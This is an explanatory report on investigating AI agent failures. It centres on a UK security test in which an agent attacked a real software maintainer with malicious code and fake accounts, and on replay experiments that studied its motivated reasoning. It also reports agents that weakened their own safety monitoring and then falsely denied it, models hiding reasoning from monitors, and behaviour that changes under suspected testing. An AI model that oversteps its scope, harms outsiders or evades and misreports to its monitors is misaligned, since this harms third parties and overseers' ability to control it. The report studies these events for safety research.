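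When researchers plant an error in a run, they know which step contains it, so they can test log readers without relying on disputed labels. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program that ranks steps by the words and word fragments they contain. The program found the exact step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

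Ambiguity explains some of that difference, but probably not most of it. The program had thousands of planted errors to learn from and only about 200 natural ones. A program that only counts words can't understand what went wrong, so the planted errors probably have distinctive wording. Zhao and colleagues also planted faults, and found that one kind left a mark that a trivial check detected every time.

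If Ma and colleagues' review is typical, about half of the labels for the long Who&When runs are doubtful. A reader who matched every certain label and, like GPT-5, 7% of the doubtful ones would score about 55%. The best current score is 39%, so doubtful labels probably account for more of the shortfall from 100% than weak reading and missing inputs combined. This rough estimate is based on one review of 29 runs, by researchers who were arguing for a different method.

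These models are right more often when developers accept an approximate location for the failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 named the exact step that caused the failure in 21.9% of failed software runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. An answer within three steps is close enough for developers to choose where to start rerunning the agent.

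## A UK security test: re-running an AI agent to learn why it acted

A developer who knows roughly where a run went wrong can start fixing the problem. When an agent has tried to harm someone, people also want to know why, which depends on what the agent believed and what it was trying to achieve. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, spent much of autumn 2026 on that question after one of their tests went wrong.

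In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and the model's cyber safeguards off. In one run the agent targeted people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

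### What the transcripts left open

AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The first warning came from network monitoring, a separate source, rather than from anyone reading the agent's transcript. The transcripts then established what the agent had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

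The transcripts were much less clear about how the agent understood its situation. It had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggests characters in an exercise. In August, AISI still wasn't sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Clearer instructions might prevent a repeat if the agent had mistaken a real person for a fictional one, but they might not if it would have attacked even knowing the person was real.

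Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, tried to distinguish three explanations. The agent might have lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. It might have had that evidence but drawn a reasonable, wrong conclusion. Or its reasoning might have been biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue the task, which they call motivated reasoning.

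### Adding facts to the agent's notes

Long runs exceed a model's context window, so the harness has the model periodically summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary from the July transcript, at the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the summary and let the agent continue from it for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the response to each command, using the original transcript where it could, so nothing reached the internet.

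The researchers wrote 16 edits, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. One edit described an account as older than the exercise, and another stated that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays with no edits, 25 with two, and so on in steps of two up to 16, for a total of 225 replays per model. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summaries and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

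With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour didn't change, and with all 16 edits in place it still went on attacking in every replay. The researchers then added a section that ordered the agent not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

This is strong evidence against the first explanation. If the agent had attacked only because its notes lacked some facts, supplying those facts should have reduced the attacks. The agent also hadn't ignored its notes, since the explicit order stopped it in most runs.

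The replays can't isolate the effect of any single fact, because each group below 16 mixed several edits chosen at random. The closest they come to testing a single change is the comparison between the groups with and without the order. The researchers had also replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in every version of the summary, including the otherwise unedited one, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the agent's own misleading notes contributed in July. "Continued attacking" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

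The experiment supports the claim that Mythos 5 had enough information to recognise the harm and did recognise it when asked. It does not establish that the agent knew it was harming someone as it acted, because asking a model about harm makes it consider harm, which it may never do while working on a task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

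The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they stated that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Bad arguments in one direction

To test the second explanation, that the models had made a reasonable mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial,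 although the actual year was 2026. Some arguments were circular, such as that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable and the other routes looked blocked.

Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of the arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think this points to motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

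The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the maintainer was real, arguments that the maintainer was a prop were likely to contain mistakes, while correct arguments would tend to look sound. A useful control would be a set of replays in which the maintainer was a prop, to see whether the model then made equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

A second experiment is more persuasive. In the 25 replays with all 16 edits, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. Opus 5, which was given only the commands and their results, judged in 18 runs that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged the evidence neutral in six runs and in favour of a link in one. The agent's answers thus moved against the evidence as its attack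 progressed. However, Opus 5 was one of the models under test, and human judges would have been a better check.

Nobody has established why Mythos 5 reasons like this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model complete a task, whether or not they were true. They call their evidence relatively indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Somebody would have to train models in different ways and compare them to settle the question, since more replays wouldn't do it.

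### One run is one sample

A language model usually generates each piece of text partly at random, so the same notes can lead to different actions. The July transcript proves that the agent could act as it did, but one run is very little evidence of how often it would.

Suppose investigators replay a run ten times without changing anything, and the agent repeats a harmful action in three. The observed rate is 30%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

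(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of replays and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.3 and n = 10, it runs from about 11% to 60%. The action could be an occasional lapse or something the agent does more often than not.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If the agent's true rate of repeating the harmful action is p, the chance of seeing no repeat in 20 replays is (1 − p)²⁰. For p = 0.14 that is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, so 20 clean replays are still just compatible with a rate near 14%. An agent with that rate would do the harmful thing about 140 times if placed in the same situation a thousand times.

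The same arithmetic applies to AISI's replays. Three attacks in 25 replays are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 30%, and 25 in 25 with a rate as low as 87%. Those ranges are far enough apart to show that the explicit order had an effect, even with such small groups. But a drop from six attacks in 25 to three could easily have been luck.

Investigators who replay one moment in one transcript learn only about that moment, however many replays they run. AISI therefore also built 100 simulated exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and ran eight models through each exercise several times.

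| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
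| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

So the July attack was not a freak event, and the problem affects more than one company's models. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text before finishing 153 of its 200 runs. AISI also ran each exercise several times, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if every run had used a different exercise.

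### What a faithful replay needs

A replay is good evidence about the original run only if it recreates the conditions that shaped the agent's behaviour. The UK replays recreated some of these conditions better than others.

| What to recreate | Why it matters | In the UK replays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | An update can change behaviour without changing the name | Mythos 5 again, with cyber safeguards off |
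| Full context, including instructions, earlier messages and summaries | A word such as "persona" may affect what the agent does | An edited summary in place of the full history |
| Tool results | The agent reacts to whatever its commands return | Invented by a model, matched to the July transcript where possible |
| Sampling settings, including reasoning effort | They affect how much the model's behaviour varies and how long it reasons | Maximum reasoning effort for nearly every model |
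| Harness and its limits | They determine when the agent must summarise, and when it must stop | A simulator with a 50-turn limit |

The tool results were the weakest match, because AISI could not reasonably let the agent attack the maintainer again. An outside investigator may also have trouble matching the first row, because a company can withdraw a model from service. Replaying an incident two years later requires the developer to have kept the old version working.

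### An agent that suspects a test

The agent may also notice that tool results are invented, which can make a replay overstate or understate the danger. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would elsewhere, while one that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual.

In 89% of the 100-exercise runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. AISI left that model out of its main analysis of the replays because nobody could tell what its attacks meant if it took the results to be fake. Mythos 5 considered that its tool results might be fabricated in only 9% of the replays, so this suspicion probably doesn't explain its attacks.

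Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI's own report, however, concludes that its results can't separate the two explanations, which seems right. To tell them apart, researchers would need scenarios realistic enough that the newer models didn't suspect a test, or records of the models' ordinary work.

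A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the idea that its conduct was being tested. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap is large enough that reasoning which doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

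The opposite error is to believe an agent when it says its surroundings are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models expressed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. They recommend that testers treat harmful conduct as important evidence even if the agent has described its target as simulated. The July case supports that rule, because the agent described its target as simulated when it was a real person.

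### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

Much of this inquiry relied on stated reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, also called its chain of thought. The best-known reason for caution in reading this text as a record of the agent's motives is an experiment reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so the reasoning usually left out something that had probably changed the answer.

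Those questions were often easy enough that the model didn't need to write out how it had used the hint. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) pursued that objection in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* and found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to do without written steps. A long cyberattack is probably such a task. But the argument weakens as models improve, and AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

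In the July inquiry, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in any of the 100 exercises, so a log of deliveries would make them look equally safe. But in their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm. This suggests that GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier, which researchers can test by removing the obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues call the written reasoning crucial to understanding the incident, but warn that they have no clear way to verify it.

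The strongest evidence against relying on it comes from Anthropic's separate inquiry into incidents in its own security tests. Anthropic explains that the model in those incidents had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor can therefore miss such behaviour even when the reasoning it reads is complete.

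Investigators also need to know whether the agent wrote the reasoning in a transcript, because AI companies often supply only a summary written by another model. When AISI ran its replays with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue, as did the original July transcript. AISI thinks the summarising model wrote these refusals. If so, they are not evidence about the agent's motives, and a reader who attributed them to the agent would wrongly conclude that it had objected and then attacked anyway.

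Stated reasoning is therefore most useful for suggesting what to change in the next replay. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even weaker evidence, because it is another self-report.

Even a developer with its own logs and models can fail to find out why an agent acted. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. The false denial might have been concealment, or it might have been an inaccurate account of the agent's work, which coding agents often give.

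### What developers should keep, and who may read it

AISI could run its replays because it had conducted the original test, kept the transcripts and had access to the models' full reasoning. An outside investigator of an ordinary accident is unlikely to have any of these advantages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what such an investigator would need and sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors, such as training data, come from how the developer built the agent. Contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, come from the agent's surroundings. Cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request, are failures in the agent's own processing.

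An incident can involve system, contextual and cognitive factors. In the July incident, a training process that rewarded finished tasks would be a system factor, the open internet connection would be a contextual factor, and the bad inferences about the maintainer would be cognitive factors. The scheme doesn't measure how much each contributed, but it helps investigators look beyond the first cause they find.

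Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers, and the organisations that deploy agents, retain three kinds of information and make it available to investigators on request:

- **Activity logs**, including the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its actions.
- **System documentation and access**, so that investigators can find out which system ran and examine it.
- **Information about the tools** that the agent used.

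These overlap heavily with the requirements for a replay and go well beyond what the public usually sees. Ezell and colleagues argue that existing incident reporting is inadequate for agents because it depends largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as reasoning and browser history.

That material is sensitive because the log of an agent that handles someone's email and documents will be full of private letters, medical questions and passwords, much of it about people who never agreed to use an AI system. The longer a company keeps such logs, the more it has to lose in a data breach and the more it can be forced to hand over in an unrelated lawsuit. Removing personal details reduces the risk, but it may also remove what the investigator needs. AISI's researchers, for example, had to know a good deal about a real maintainer's public profile to judge whether the agent's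 inferences were reasonable.

AISI and Anthropic dealt with this by letting only a small number of researchers at each organisation analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group could see versions with sensitive information removed. The published report uses placeholders for the people involved. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for its own review. This outside review matters because readers of the published report can't check its judgements against the full record. For its separate incidents, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR.

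Companies could also delete routine logs after a fixed time and keep the relevant ones longer once somebody reports a problem. This works for incidents that are discovered quickly. But after July, according to iTnews, AISI searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, which was possible only because it had kept them.
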